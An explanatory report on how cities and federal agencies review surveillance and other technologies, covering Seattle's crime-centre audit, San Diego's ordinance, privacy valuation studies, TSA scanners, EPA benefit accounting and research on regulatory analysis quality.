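The Policing Project published its 77-page audit, with 19 recommendations, on 9 November 2026. KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026) reported that the audit takes no position on whether the centre should continue or expand. The auditors thought Seattle had a solid foundation for governing the centre, but with significant gaps.

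Several of the gaps arose because no binding rule required the existing practice. The police said they deleted ordinary video after five days, but no written policy required this, and they could have extended the period to 30 days without changing any policy. Axon's promise to leave new surveillance features off by default was also informal. Video that the police saved for an investigation stayed on Axon's servers indefinitely, so it could be obtained years later through a subpoena or public records request.

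One written rule did very little to limit how the system was used. Official policy allowed the centre to assist with "serious and violent" crimes, but the auditors found that the police interpreted this to include misdemeanours of all kinds. A councillor reading the policy in 2024 would reasonably have expected much narrower use, and a harm-benefit judgement based on it would have covered a fraction of the system's real use.

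The most controversial recommendation was that police should generally need a warrant before using footage from several cameras to reconstruct where a person had been. They would not need one to follow a suspect during an emergency or to look at video of a crime scene. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project accepted that the requirement was "a hard pill" for the police but argued that it would not impede a justified investigation, because officers could always ask a judge.

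The audit did not evaluate effectiveness. Barry Friedman, founder of the Policing Project, had told Barnett in March that this was a job for social scientists, who would need a control group and some way to tell whether the police could have solved a case without the cameras. *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the auditors also left out cybersecurity and the suspended plate readers. The omission of cybersecurity is surprising because Wilson had cited the security of data on Axon's servers as one reason for the pause.

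### How the police counted success

The auditors called the evidence that such surveillance helps prevent or solve crime "thin" and explained what was wrong with the Seattle police's own figures.

The police reported that the crime centre had assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and that its support had helped to close 10 of them. But they counted any action by an analyst as support, including checking a camera that showed nothing useful. Ten out of 17 is 59%, and American police forces clear roughly 60% of homicides in a typical recent year, so this is about what one would expect if checking the cameras had made no difference. The comparison does not establish whether the cameras helped. Seattle's usual rate may differ, and analysts may have worked on harder cases than average, in which case the cameras could have helped a good deal.

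The police also said that officers were three times more likely to arrest a suspect when analysts supported them. This difference could arise even if analysts didn't help, because most of the centre's work is on emergency calls, where the suspect may still be nearby. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 calls concern a crime in progress and 30% of these end in an arrest, while only 8% of the other 800 do. If analysts work on 100 of the crimes in progress and contribute nothing useful, 30 of those calls still end in an arrest. The remaining 900 calls lead to 94 arrests, or about 10%. Calls with an analyst's support are therefore nearly three times as likely to end in an arrest.

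If the police counted the 561 violent crime cases in the same way, that figure has the same weakness. Video has probably helped detectives in some cases, but it is hard to know how many cases would have stayed unsolved without it, and whether solving them was worth the loss of privacy and the $3.5 million that the city spent on cameras in 2025.

The University of Pennsylvania study is meant to answer the first part. Anthony Braga and Lisa Barao of the university's Crime and Justice Policy Lab lead it, and the inspector general oversees it. The study covers crime, investigation outcomes, police operations and residents' views of the centre. The city expects results early in 2027.

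### The decision of 10 November

Wilson announced the expansion the day after the audit appeared. That timing is weak evidence that nobody had considered the findings, because the Policing Project had worked with city officials for eight months and Wilson had signalled for some time that the audit was the last step before a decision.

Barnett (2026), in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*, reports that Mayor Wilson acknowledged that no controlled experiment had shown the cameras to work. Conversations with officers and the centre's staff had persuaded her that the cameras helped, and she gave particular weight to the argument that a short-staffed police force needs all the help it can get. Andre Sayles, the interim police chief, said the cameras were a big part of the reason Seattle had no homicides in June, but a single month is far too short to show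 that.

Kettle openly disagreed with the auditors about the evidence. He said that 100 crimes might be the work of 10 people committing 10 each, so catching one of them after the second crime would prevent the next eight. A small number of people do tend to commit a large share of crimes, and the argument would be a good one if cameras led to arrests that would not otherwise have happened. The Pennsylvania team is studying whether they do. Eddie Lin, another councillor, said that the city was supposed to get the reports before expanding and that he wished the mayor had waited.

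The audit led to some commitments. Wilson promised clearer rules on permitted uses, access logs, retention and outside requests. An advisory group would develop policies on private cameras, protests and where to place future cameras. If law enforcement requested data and the city could not legally refuse, the city would shut the system down for at least 60 days. Wilson acknowledged that some risk would remain even if the city implemented every recommendation.

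Most of these safeguards will arrive after the decision to expand. The city will spend several months working through the recommendations, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026). The police again agreed to publish a dashboard on the centre's use, first promised in 2024, and to write a single policy covering all surveillance, first promised in 2025. They had completed neither, which is some reason to doubt the timetable. Wilson could have made the new cameras conditional on both.

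Wilson did not adopt the warrant requirement. She and a police spokesman said that the police did not use the system to track people after the fact, and the spokesman explained that following someone from camera to camera was too cumbersome. This reason for leaving the requirement out is not very convincing. The audit, as Barnett describes it, found that analysts did go back through footage to trace suspects' movements. If that is correct, the police are already carrying out the searches that the rule was meant to control. Even if the mayor and police are right, the rule would barely affect police work today and would be in place when better software made tracking easy.

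Seattle's review delayed police cameras in two neighbourhoods by about eight months, limited the stadium cameras to the World Cup, and may turn several unwritten practices into binding rules. But it never required the police to show that the cameras worked. The council approved the pilot on the promise of an evaluation, then expanded it before the evaluation had started, and the mayor expanded it again a few months before the results were due.

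### What never reaches Seattle's council

The city can also adopt new products under reports that the council approved years earlier. City staff must submit any non-standard technology to the privacy office, which decides whether it needs an impact report. Only one of the 105 requests in the second quarter of 2026 required a new report. It was for fire department drones that would send live video to commanders without recording it.

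Seattle Information Technology lists 13 other surveillance technologies for the quarter, all for the police. Two were exempt, and existing reports covered the other 11. Seven of those 11 were products for copying, searching or decrypting data on computers and phones, and a single report on "extraction tools" covered all seven.

Many of these decisions look sensible, since a new public process each time a detective's laptop is replaced would do little good. Others are harder to judge. Passware Kit Ultimate detects and breaks encryption, and the office treated it as similar to approved tools that extract data from phones. The police bomb squad's request for another Spot robot was also approved under an existing report on remotely operated vehicles, which is probably right as long as only the bomb squad uses the robot.

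The office publishes its reason for every decision, so anyone can challenge a decision. But it checks whether a product has capabilities or uses that the existing report does not cover. It does not consider whether buying seven such products, rather than one or two, changes how often the police search people's devices.

### San Diego's streetlights

The technology that led to San Diego's ordinance was first meant to save electricity. In 2016 the city council approved a plan to install energy-efficient streetlights, more than 3,000 of which carried cameras and sensors. Officials said the data would help manage traffic and parking. The police began using the video in investigations in 2018, and most residents found out only later. In September 2020, after months of protest, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras off until the city had rules for them.

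The council first approved a surveillance ordinance that November and gave it final approval in 2022. Like Seattle's law, it covered existing tools as well as new ones. Departments had to submit each tool to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board and then to the council. Unlike Seattle's law, it set a deadline for existing tools, initially one year, after which departments could not keep using them without approval.

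San Diego staff counted about 300 technologies. Seattle had cleared its 28 at roughly four a year, and at that rate San Diego would have needed 75 years. To finish within one year, San Diego's volunteers would have had to review almost six a week.

As the first deadline approached in 2023, officials argued that the process threatened ordinary services because departments would have to switch off equipment that nobody thought of as surveillance. The council moved the deadline to September 2026. Even with the extension, the board would have to review about two technologies a week for three years.

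Supporters of the ordinance replied that the delay was avoidable. The city had known since November 2020 that a law was likely, and could have listed its tools, hired staff to write the reports and put the most intrusive technologies first. They have a good case, because the police could evidently produce the documents when they needed approval for something new. In 2023 the police took a proposal for about 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers through the process. The board recommended against it, and the council approved it that August.

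But officials were right that the law's scope was a problem. Seattle's experience with the spotting scope suggests that a broad definition uses up reviewers' time on equipment that worries almost nobody, and a volunteer board has very little time. San Diego's deadline made this worse. A late review in Seattle left the tool in use, so the public bore the consequences, but in San Diego it could have interrupted a service. That gave officials a strong argument for changing the law whenever reviews fell behind.

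In 2024 San Diego's council exempted some kinds of technology from the ordinance. This was a reasonable way to shorten the queue, but an exemption based on what a device is for can miss what the police later do with it. San Diego should have recognised this risk better than most cities, because the streetlights had looked like ordinary infrastructure when the council approved them.

### Fifty-four technologies and one vote

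In December 2025 the San Diego council voted 5–3 to let the police continue using 54 technologies, including the plate readers. The three votes against suggest that councillors did not treat the matter as routine. But one vote covered all 54 technologies, so a councillor who objected to the plate readers but not to the bomb squad's equipment would have found it hard to express that view. The margin is therefore little evidence of what councillors thought of the other 53.

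The police also had an undisclosed contract for Flock Nova, a product that lets officers search plate reader data together with other records. Combining these sources can reveal much more about a person than any one of them does alone, which was also the main concern about Seattle's crime centre. Volunteer reviewers could have read all 54 entries without learning of the contract, because it wasn't listed. Finding an unlisted contract requires comparing the list with the city's purchasing records.

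It is unclear whether San Diego met the September 2026 deadline. A high completion rate would not necessarily mean that the city had reviewed most of the technologies on its list, because it could also shorten the list by exempting some.

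## Putting a value on widely spread harms

Supporters of Seattle's cameras could cite 561 violent crime cases that the crime centre had reportedly helped to solve, but opponents had no comparable figure for the harm to people who walked past the cameras. This is a common problem with diffuse harms, which are spread thinly over many people or over society as a whole. Examples include loss of privacy in public places and a general wariness about what one reads or says.

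### Why small losses drop out of the balance

One resident's share of a widely spread harm is usually too small to justify attending a council meeting, let alone suing. The harm may also come years later, when somebody searches old footage for a purpose that nobody had considered when it was recorded, and the person in the footage may never find out. Part of the harm is that people avoid activities such as protests, and no city department records what they avoid. The department that wants the technology does have good reason to count its benefits, such as solved cases or money saved.

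Reviewing technologies one at a time makes this worse. Suppose a city reviews five tools separately and concludes each time that the average resident gains $2 and loses $1. If the police can combine the data from all five, the total loss may be $15 rather than $5. The total gain is only $10, so the average resident would be $5 worse off even though each tool seemed worth approving.

### What people say their privacy is worth

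Economists often value things that have no market price by finding out what people would give up for them. A researcher can measure how much someone would pay to gain some privacy (willingness to pay), or how much they would need to be paid to give it up (willingness to accept). For small sums, standard theory predicts that the two amounts will be close.

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Over three weekend days, research assistants who did not know the hypotheses offered women entering two clothing shops a gift card for completing a short survey, and 349 took part. The survey was a decoy, and the researchers were studying which of two cards each woman kept. One was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link its purchases to the shopper's name. Some women were given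 one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between them.

| Starting position | Shoppers | Took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Already held the anonymous card | 71 | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Already held the identified card | 62 | 9.7% |

The women's starting position changed the share who chose privacy by a factor of five, though it should not have mattered because they all had the same two options. They evidently understood the offer, because 95.7% of a separate group took the anonymous card when it was also worth more. The order in which the options were described had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance.

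To get a rough valuation, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that privacy was worth $2 to each woman who chose the anonymous card and nothing to the others. The average is then $1.04 among those who started with privacy and $0.19 among those who started without it, a ratio of 5.47. They cite a review that put the average ratio for ordinary private goods at 2.92. The 5.47 ratio compares two percentages at a single price, so it might be quite different at $1 or $20. The women were also giving up very little, since letting academics see where you shop is much milder than letting the police see where you go.

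An earlier draft, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein's *What is privacy worth?*, also reports this gap in online experiments. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found a much larger gap in a survey of Americans published in 2019. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it.

Both kinds of answer may be too low, because people can hardly put a price on uses of their data they don't know about. A newer paper, *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, argues that most of this research asks people about access to their data and so misses the costs that follow when a company sells that data to others.

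### A camera network and its break-even point

In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large the unmeasured harm would have to be to reverse the decision, then judges whether a harm of that size is plausible. This avoids pricing the harm directly.

A hypothetical city of 700,000 people is considering a camera network. After paying for equipment, staff and maintenance, the city expects a net benefit of $2.5 million a year, before counting any loss of privacy. That is about $3.57 per resident. If the average resident's loss of privacy is worth more than that each year, the network does more harm than good.

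Suppose a survey finds that the average resident would pay $1 a year to avoid the cameras. The city could use the ratios above to convert this into willingness to accept.

| Measure of the loss | Per resident | Whole city | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | $1.00 | $0.7 million | +$1.8 million |
| Willingness to accept, ratio for ordinary goods (2.92) | $2.92 | $2.0 million | +$0.5 million |
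| Willingness to accept, gift-card ratio (5.47) | $5.47 | $3.8 million | −$1.3 million |
| Willingness to accept, ratio from the 2019 survey (16) | $16.00 | $11.2 million | −$8.7 million |

With the gift-card ratio, the choice of measure decides the outcome whenever willingness to pay falls between $0.65 and $3.57. Without inventing any numbers, an analyst who wanted the cameras could use the lower measure and an opponent could use the higher one.

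The right measure depends partly on what residents are entitled to at the start. Willingness to accept fits better if they have a right to walk through the city unrecorded, because the police are then asking them to give something up. If the police may film public places as they like, residents are asking for a favour, so willingness to pay fits better. In its current guidance, OMB accepts both in principle but considers willingness to pay easier to measure. A practical drawback of willingness to pay is that poorer people can't afford to pay as much for the same thing, which matters if a city puts most of its cameras in poor neighbourhoods.

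The timing of a survey also matters. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy come to value it less and give more of it away. A city that installed cameras before surveying residents would probably get a low value for privacy, which it could use to justify more cameras. Seattle's first 28 reviews all concerned tools already in use, so a survey done for those reviews would have had the same problem.

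The median can also mislead. If 95% of residents don't mind the cameras and the other 5% would each need $80 a year to accept them, the total loss is $2.8 million and the network fails the harm-benefit test. An estimate based on the median answer would put the loss at zero. The draft of the gift-card paper gives some reason to worry about this, because people's valuations were not normally distributed.

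The $3.57 threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of benefits. If the police have credited the cameras with every case in which an analyst glanced at one, and the true net benefit is half as large, the threshold falls to $1.79. Break-even analysis helps most when the threshold is extreme. Most people would doubt that a camera network does $350 of harm a year to the average resident, but would accept that it might do three cents' worth. With a threshold of $3.57, the council still has to judge whether the harm to the average resident is greater than that.

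### What people stopped reading

The shoppers in Pittsburgh knew they were making a choice, but someone who avoids a topic because the government might be watching may not mention it to a researcher. Other researchers have therefore looked for signs of this caution, often called a chilling effect, in internet traffic. They got the chance in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that revealed monitoring of internet use on a huge scale.

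*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google data from eleven countries on 282 search terms that raters had scored for sensitivity. In the United States, searches for terms that might interest the government fell slightly while searches overall kept growing. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for such words "a wild exaggeration". Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the decline at 5% and says that it did not last.

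The first version of the study showed no such change outside the United States, which made the other countries a useful comparison. According to Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, a 2015 version reported smaller but significant falls abroad as well. This is plausible, since the NSA also monitored foreigners, but it leaves the study without a comparison group that the news should not have affected. IZA World of Labor urges caution about all research of this kind because Google does not fully explain how it produces the data and cannot always tell where a search came from.

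Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for the same thing on Wikipedia. He found 48 English articles matching terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million. To check that the topics were sensitive, he asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62 on a five-point scale, which is not a strong reaction.

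Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. A before-and-after comparison can make a trend that was already under way look like a sudden change, so Penney also fitted a line to each period and measured the break between them. The break was an immediate fall of 995,085 views, over 30% of the May total.

One article, on Hamas, had a large influence on the results. It averaged about 72,000 views in most months but passed 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during wars in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate fall in views was just under 25%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 26,000 a month after June 2013. The trend did not change significantly when the article was included. The evidence is therefore stronger for a sudden drop than for a lasting one.

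Even the sudden drop may partly have been a return to normal, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles about terrorism just before the disclosures. Penney had no true control group, though he compared the terrorism articles with others on security and with the most popular pages on Wikipedia. The Google study makes a chilling effect more believable because it used different data, but both studies depend on the same event. An experiment can avoid that problem by randomly choosing whom to remind of surveillance. In one that Elizabeth Stoycheff published in 2016, a reminder of government monitoring made some people less willing to express opinions online that they thought were unpopular.

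None of this gives a council a dollar figure. If each unread article is valued at ten cents, the smaller of Penney's estimates, about 694,000 fewer views in a month, would be a loss of about $69,000 a month across the English-speaking world, which is trivial. But readers may not be the ones who lose most. Penney told reporters that if people avoid learning about terrorism and national security, it is "a real threat to proper democratic debate" (The Intercept, 2016). Other citizens bear that harm, and a survey of what readers would pay for their own privacy can't measure it.

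American courts have been reluctant to recognise such harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people who said army surveillance had chilled their speech could not sue over a "subjective" chill without a specific present harm or a threat of one. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance as too speculative. Judges have good reasons for asking a plaintiff to show an injury, but the rule may leave no one able to sue over a harm spread across millions of people.

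### Body scanners at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using body scanners in 2008. Metal detectors miss plastic explosives, such as the bomb a passenger hid in his underwear on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. In 2011 a federal court ordered the agency to consult the public on a rule. The agency published the final rule and its analysis in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). By then it had about 793 machines at nearly 157 airports. The Mercatus Center had described the analysis of the proposed rule as an attempt to justify a technology the agency had already adopted.

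TSA put the scanners' cost at $2.1 billion over ten years, or $204.57 million a year after discounting. It could not estimate how many attacks the scanners would prevent, so it worked out how many they would need to prevent to cover their cost. For a bomb on a Boeing 737-700, it assumed that everyone on board would die, about 110 people at typical occupancy, and valued each death at $9.1 million. Adding the aircraft and the emergency response brought the total to $1,075 million. That is 5.25 times the annual cost, so the scanners would pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 5.25 years. For an Airbus A380, which carries far more people, one every 23.5 years would be enough.

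The arithmetic is clear and TSA published its assumptions, but it did not say publicly how often it expected the scanners to prevent an attack, and it kept its risk analysis secret. Critics commenting on the rule pointed out that no attack from an American airport had succeeded since 2001, including in the years before the scanners. TSA replied that deterrence might explain this. It also acknowledged that its recent examples of bombs hidden on passengers came from flights that began abroad, where its scanners would not have been in place. Readers therefore know what the scanners must achieve but have little basis for judging whether they achieve it. Any rare disaster presents this difficulty, and it would be greater for a catastrophe caused by AI because there are no past cases.

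Break-even analysis can also show how large an unmeasured harm would have to be for a rule's costs to exceed its benefits. The OMB definition that TSA quoted includes this calculation, but TSA only calculated how small the unmeasured benefits could be. If the scanners prevented one attack on a 737-700 every four years, the benefit would be about $269 million a year, or $64 million more than the measured cost. With 500 million scans a year, the rule's costs would then exceed its benefits if the average passenger's loss of privacy was worth more than 13 cents a scan.

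In its summary table of costs and benefits, TSA entered "N/A" for costs it could not quantify. It said that it had discussed privacy in words when it proposed the rule and that no commenter had offered a method for pricing it. Yet TSA's own figures provided some evidence of how much passengers valued avoiding the scanner. It had estimated in 2013 that 1.8% of passengers refused the scanner and chose a pat-down, which took an extra 150 seconds. At the agency's value of $43.44 an hour, each of them gave up $1.81 worth of time, in addition to accepting the pat-down. Some were worried about radiation rather than privacy, and we can infer little from the figure about other passengers. TSA counted the extra time as a cost, but its accounts included no other cost for objections to the scanners.

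The table of alternatives was inconsistent about privacy. It listed "no additional perceived privacy concerns" as an advantage of metal detectors, but listed only equipment, staff and training as disadvantages of scanners. In the full analysis, reprinted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI v. DHS, No. 16-1135, Joint Appendix Volume 1* (2016), TSA explained that airlines would spend too little on security because much of the cost of an attack would fall on other people. The same reasoning applies to an agency when the loss of privacy falls on passengers.

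*Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart, 2013), a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, had complained that the proposal took the scanners as given and so denied their effect on privacy. The final rule did protect privacy in one important way, by requiring software that shows a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger's body. But Congress had already ordered this in 2012, and every machine had used such software since May 2013, so this protection can't be credited to the analysis.

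Opponents sued, arguing that TSA had not considered privacy sufficiently. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017), an unpublished judgment, the D.C. Circuit found the agency's answers adequate and deferred to it on national security. An agency can evidently satisfy a court without putting a monetary value on a widely spread harm.

### Air pollution without a price

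The federal government had a method for putting a dollar value on the widely spread harm from air pollution, but gave it up. Fine particles and ozone slightly raise many people's risk of illness and early death. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for 10 million people. It prevents ten deaths a year on average, though nobody will ever know whom it saved. To value such a benefit, economists study what people accept in exchange for small risks, such as the extra wages in dangerous jobs. A value of $9.1 million per death means that a typical person values avoiding a one-in-a-million risk at about $9.10. For 10 million people, the benefit is $91 million a year.

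The EPA had priced health benefits this way for decades. The method works because researchers have measured both how pollution affects death rates and how people trade money against risk. Neither kind of evidence is as strong for privacy.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone. The change came in the analysis for a rule that weakened pollution limits for fossil-fuel turbines at power plants (GBH, 2026). According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change would apply to all proposals from the agency's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

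The EPA explained that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetising a health effect did not mean ignoring it. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions and would resume monetising health effects once it had better models. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics research institute Resources for the Future, objected that the agency was still counting the costs to industry.

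Agencies can express the uncertainty about these benefits as a range. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that in 2024 the agency estimated the benefits of its turbine rule at $27 million to $92 million a year. A rule with benefits in that range is worth having if it costs $20 million a year and not worth having if it costs $100 million, whichever estimate in the range is right. The uncertainty affects the decision only when the cost falls within the range. Without the range, all three cases look equally doubtful. Readers are also left to compare a cost in dollars with a benefit in tons of pollution, and most don't know how a ton of nitrogen oxides affects people's lungs.

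### Whether to put numbers on such harms

Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, has made the best-known case for quantifying harms and benefits. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that people who picture a vivid danger tend to ignore how unlikely it is, so they demand expensive protection against rare disasters and neglect duller risks that kill more people. An analysis in dollars forces officials to compare the two. When they can't put a dollar value on something important, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis.

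Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, went further in a 2016 article on unquantified benefits. They argued that an official who calls a benefit unquantifiable, but says it justifies the cost, has already made an unstated estimate. They would have agencies publish their best guess, however rough, so that others can criticise it and later evidence can improve it. By their reasoning, a council that approves the imaginary camera network has judged that the average resident loses less than $3.57 a year, and should state that judgment openly.

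The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made the opposite case in *Priceless* (2004). They argued that prices for life, health and nature rest on artificial survey questions, or on the wages of workers who may have had little choice. They also argued that adding everything up conceals who loses, that discounting gives less weight to harms to future generations, and that anything without a price tends to be left out. With Rachel Massey, they later argued that cost-benefit analysis would have counted against some of the great successes of American environmental policy, including the removal of lead from petrol in the 1970s. A good reply to that example is that the EPA's own cost-benefit analysis strongly supported a further cut in lead in 1985, because by then researchers knew much more about what lead does to children.

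TSA quoted both sides in defence of its scanners. It cited Sunstein's remark that fear is a real social cost to argue that its figures understated the benefit of preventing an attack, but it gave no similar weight to passengers' unease at being scanned. It also cited Ackerman and Heinzerling's view that attaching arbitrary numbers to the chance of a terrorist attack is "ridiculous". The EPA's complaint about false precision also resembles an argument from *Priceless*, but the agency used it to stop pricing the benefits of cleaner air, which was not what Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted. Agencies can use doubts about numbers to protect the public or to avoid an inconvenient result.

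Masur and Posner are more convincing on air pollution, where decades of research support a usable range of values and a missing figure will probably be counted as zero. Ackerman and Heinzerling are more convincing on privacy, at least for now, because estimates of its value can vary by a factor of five or sixteen with the wording of the question. A single best guess then mostly reflects which question the analyst chose. A city would do better to publish the break-even figure, with estimates on both measures, than a single value for its residents' privacy.

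### Limits that no total can override

Some objections to surveillance don't depend on the size of the total. Suppose the imaginary camera network lets the police record everyone who attends one mosque, and each of its 5,000 members would need $400 a year to accept this. If nobody else minds, the network's benefits still exceed the members' combined loss of $2 million by $500,000, and a council that relied on the total would approve it.

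The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a right can defeat a policy even if the policy would benefit the community as a whole. On this view, the council should not have weighed the worshippers' loss against everyone else's gain. A rule against recording people at worship would prohibit that use of the cameras before anyone calculated its harms and benefits. The Californian bans on facial recognition work in a similar way.

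Legal rights are often less absolute than this. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts decide what is reasonable largely by weighing the intrusion against the government's interest. TSA's rule cites a 2014 appeals court decision that upheld the scanners because the government's interest in preventing terrorism "outweighs the degree of intrusion". It also cites a Supreme Court ruling that a search can be reasonable even if a less intrusive one was possible. On that point, the Constitution restricts police less than Berkeley's ordinance does, because the ordinance includes a test of alternatives.

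European Union law comes closer to a fixed limit. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government may restrict a right if the restriction is proportionate, but it must always respect the "essence" of the right. The EU's Court of Justice applied this limit in 2015, in a case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought after the Snowden disclosures. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life, which means no benefit could justify such a law. The court has seldom gone that far, and it still decides most cases on proportionality, by weighing the benefits of a restriction against its harms.

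Fixed limits can also rule out beneficial uses. A ban on facial recognition prevents the police from using it to find a kidnapped child, and people who support the ban have to accept that or write an exception. Somebody must also decide where the essence of a right ends. The warrant requirement that auditors proposed in Seattle is more flexible. The police could still reconstruct a person's movements if a judge first found good reason to suspect that person, and neither the judge nor the council would need to know how much the average resident values privacy.

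## Statistical tests of review capacity, courts and forecasts

An agency's justification is a forecast of what will happen if the project goes ahead, whether the agency prices the harms or describes them in words. In *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, Harrington and Morgenstern surveyed the research on such forecasts in US regulation and found a fair amount of work that judged the analyses as documents, but much less on whether they had led to better regulations. A few statistical studies have since examined what agencies and reviewers did differently when an analysis was good, and what happened to the rule afterwards.

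### What goes with a better analysis

In *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Ellig and Fike (2016) studied 71 large proposed rules that cleared OIRA between 2008 and 2010. They took each rule's score from the Mercatus Report Card, counting clarity and documentation as well as the analysis itself, for a maximum of 40. The average was 24, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

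They then recorded what each agency had done before proposing its rule and how long OIRA had spent reviewing it. Using regression, which estimates how much the score differs with one factor while holding the others constant, they got these results from two of their models:

| Factor | Rules affected | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Agency had published an earlier notice or request for information | 34 | +3.7 to +4.2 |
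| Agency had consulted state, local or tribal governments | 12 | +3.8 to +3.9 |
| Agency had used an advisory committee | 32 | +1.1 to +1.6, weak evidence |
| Agency had held a public meeting before proposing the rule | 23 | −4.2 to −4.8 |
| OIRA review of average length (62 days), compared with none | All | +3.4 to +4.0 |
| OIRA had only an acting head | 10 | −2.7 to −2.8 |

Most of these differences are large. An earlier notice, for example, goes with a rise of more than three-quarters of a standard deviation.

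Each extra day of review adds less benefit than the one before. In the simpler of the two models, a review of *t* days adds about 0.08*t* − 0.0004*t*² points, which is 2.0 points after 30 days and 3.4 after 62, peaking at 4.0 after 100 days before falling. On these estimates, an extra month helps much more when OIRA's review would have been rushed than when it was already long. The exact peak is uncertain because few rules had very long reviews.

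Rushing by agencies seems to do harm too. The Bush administration had set itself a deadline of 1 June 2008 for proposing rules it wanted to finish. Rules that cleared OIRA after that date, but that agencies still finalized between the election and the inauguration, scored about seven points lower. Haste is one explanation, but politics may also have mattered more than analysis in those months, or OIRA may have had too many rules to review.

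### Whether review time improves the analysis

A careful analysis may lengthen OIRA's review simply because it takes longer to read. Ellig and Fike acknowledge this possibility and could find no convincing way to rule it out. Review time is also a rough measure of effort, since a draft can wait unread for weeks. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, used more than 22,000 reviewed regulations to argue that explaining what OIRA does requires considering its organisational capacity as well as politics.

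Ellig and Fike tried to deal with the problem statistically for the agencies' own steps. They used outside circumstances, such as court deadlines, to predict whether an agency would publish an early notice or hold a meeting, then tested whether those predictions were associated with better scores. The results hardly changed. But the method works only if the outside circumstances affect the analysis only through those steps, and a court deadline could easily make an agency hurry its analysis. The main model also has 30 explanatory variables for 71 rules, so a few unusual rules could shift the results.

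Some of these results are fragile, including the finding on advisory committees. In Ellig and Fike's 2013 working paper, which has the same title as the published version and uses the same rules, advisory committees did not improve the total score and seemed to weaken the benefit of OIRA's review. In the published version, which uses different controls and a different score, they appear mildly helpful.

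The examples in the article are more persuasive than the regressions because they show how an analysis improved. When the Department of Energy sets an efficiency standard for an appliance, it first publishes a preliminary analysis of several possible standards without proposing any of them. For refrigerators, the department left repair costs out of this analysis because it had no data on them. Manufacturers replied that efficient models have more parts that break, and that the parts cost more. The department then estimated repair costs using an earlier rule, *Consumer Reports* and the retailer Best Buy. Critics also questioned its reliance on household surveys to estimate electricity use, so it obtained meter readings from real appliances.

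These improvements came from outsiders who had information the department lacked, and they came before it had chosen a standard. Consulting states seems to help with analysing alternatives in particular, as it was the only early step associated with a better score for that. Before a 2008 rule on gas pipelines, for instance, groups that included state regulators discussed model state laws, voluntary guidance and several kinds of federal rule, and the department's analysis then compared most of these options.

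The negative result for public meetings is surprising, and it matters for surveillance ordinances, which rely heavily on them. Ellig and Fike suggest that a meeting may let powerful groups strike a deal before anyone has done the analysis, or that agencies write less down when the main parties have already heard it. Both explanations concern meetings held before the agency publishes its proposal, whereas under a surveillance ordinance the report normally comes before the meeting. The 2013 paper's finding on later meetings, which are closer to city council hearings, is more encouraging. Agencies that had committed to holding one explained more fully how they had used their analysis, though the analysis itself was no better.

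### OIRA's staff and workload

If review improves analysis, the number of reviewers should matter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) gives OIRA's staff as 90 in 1981, a low of 43 in 2015, 55 in 2023 and an estimated 58 in 2025. The early figures count positions rather than full-time-equivalent employees, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* puts the 1981 figure at 75. The Center's *Regulators' Budget Report* found that regulatory agencies' full-time staff had grown by 96% since 1981 by the time of that report, while OIRA's had fallen by 33%.

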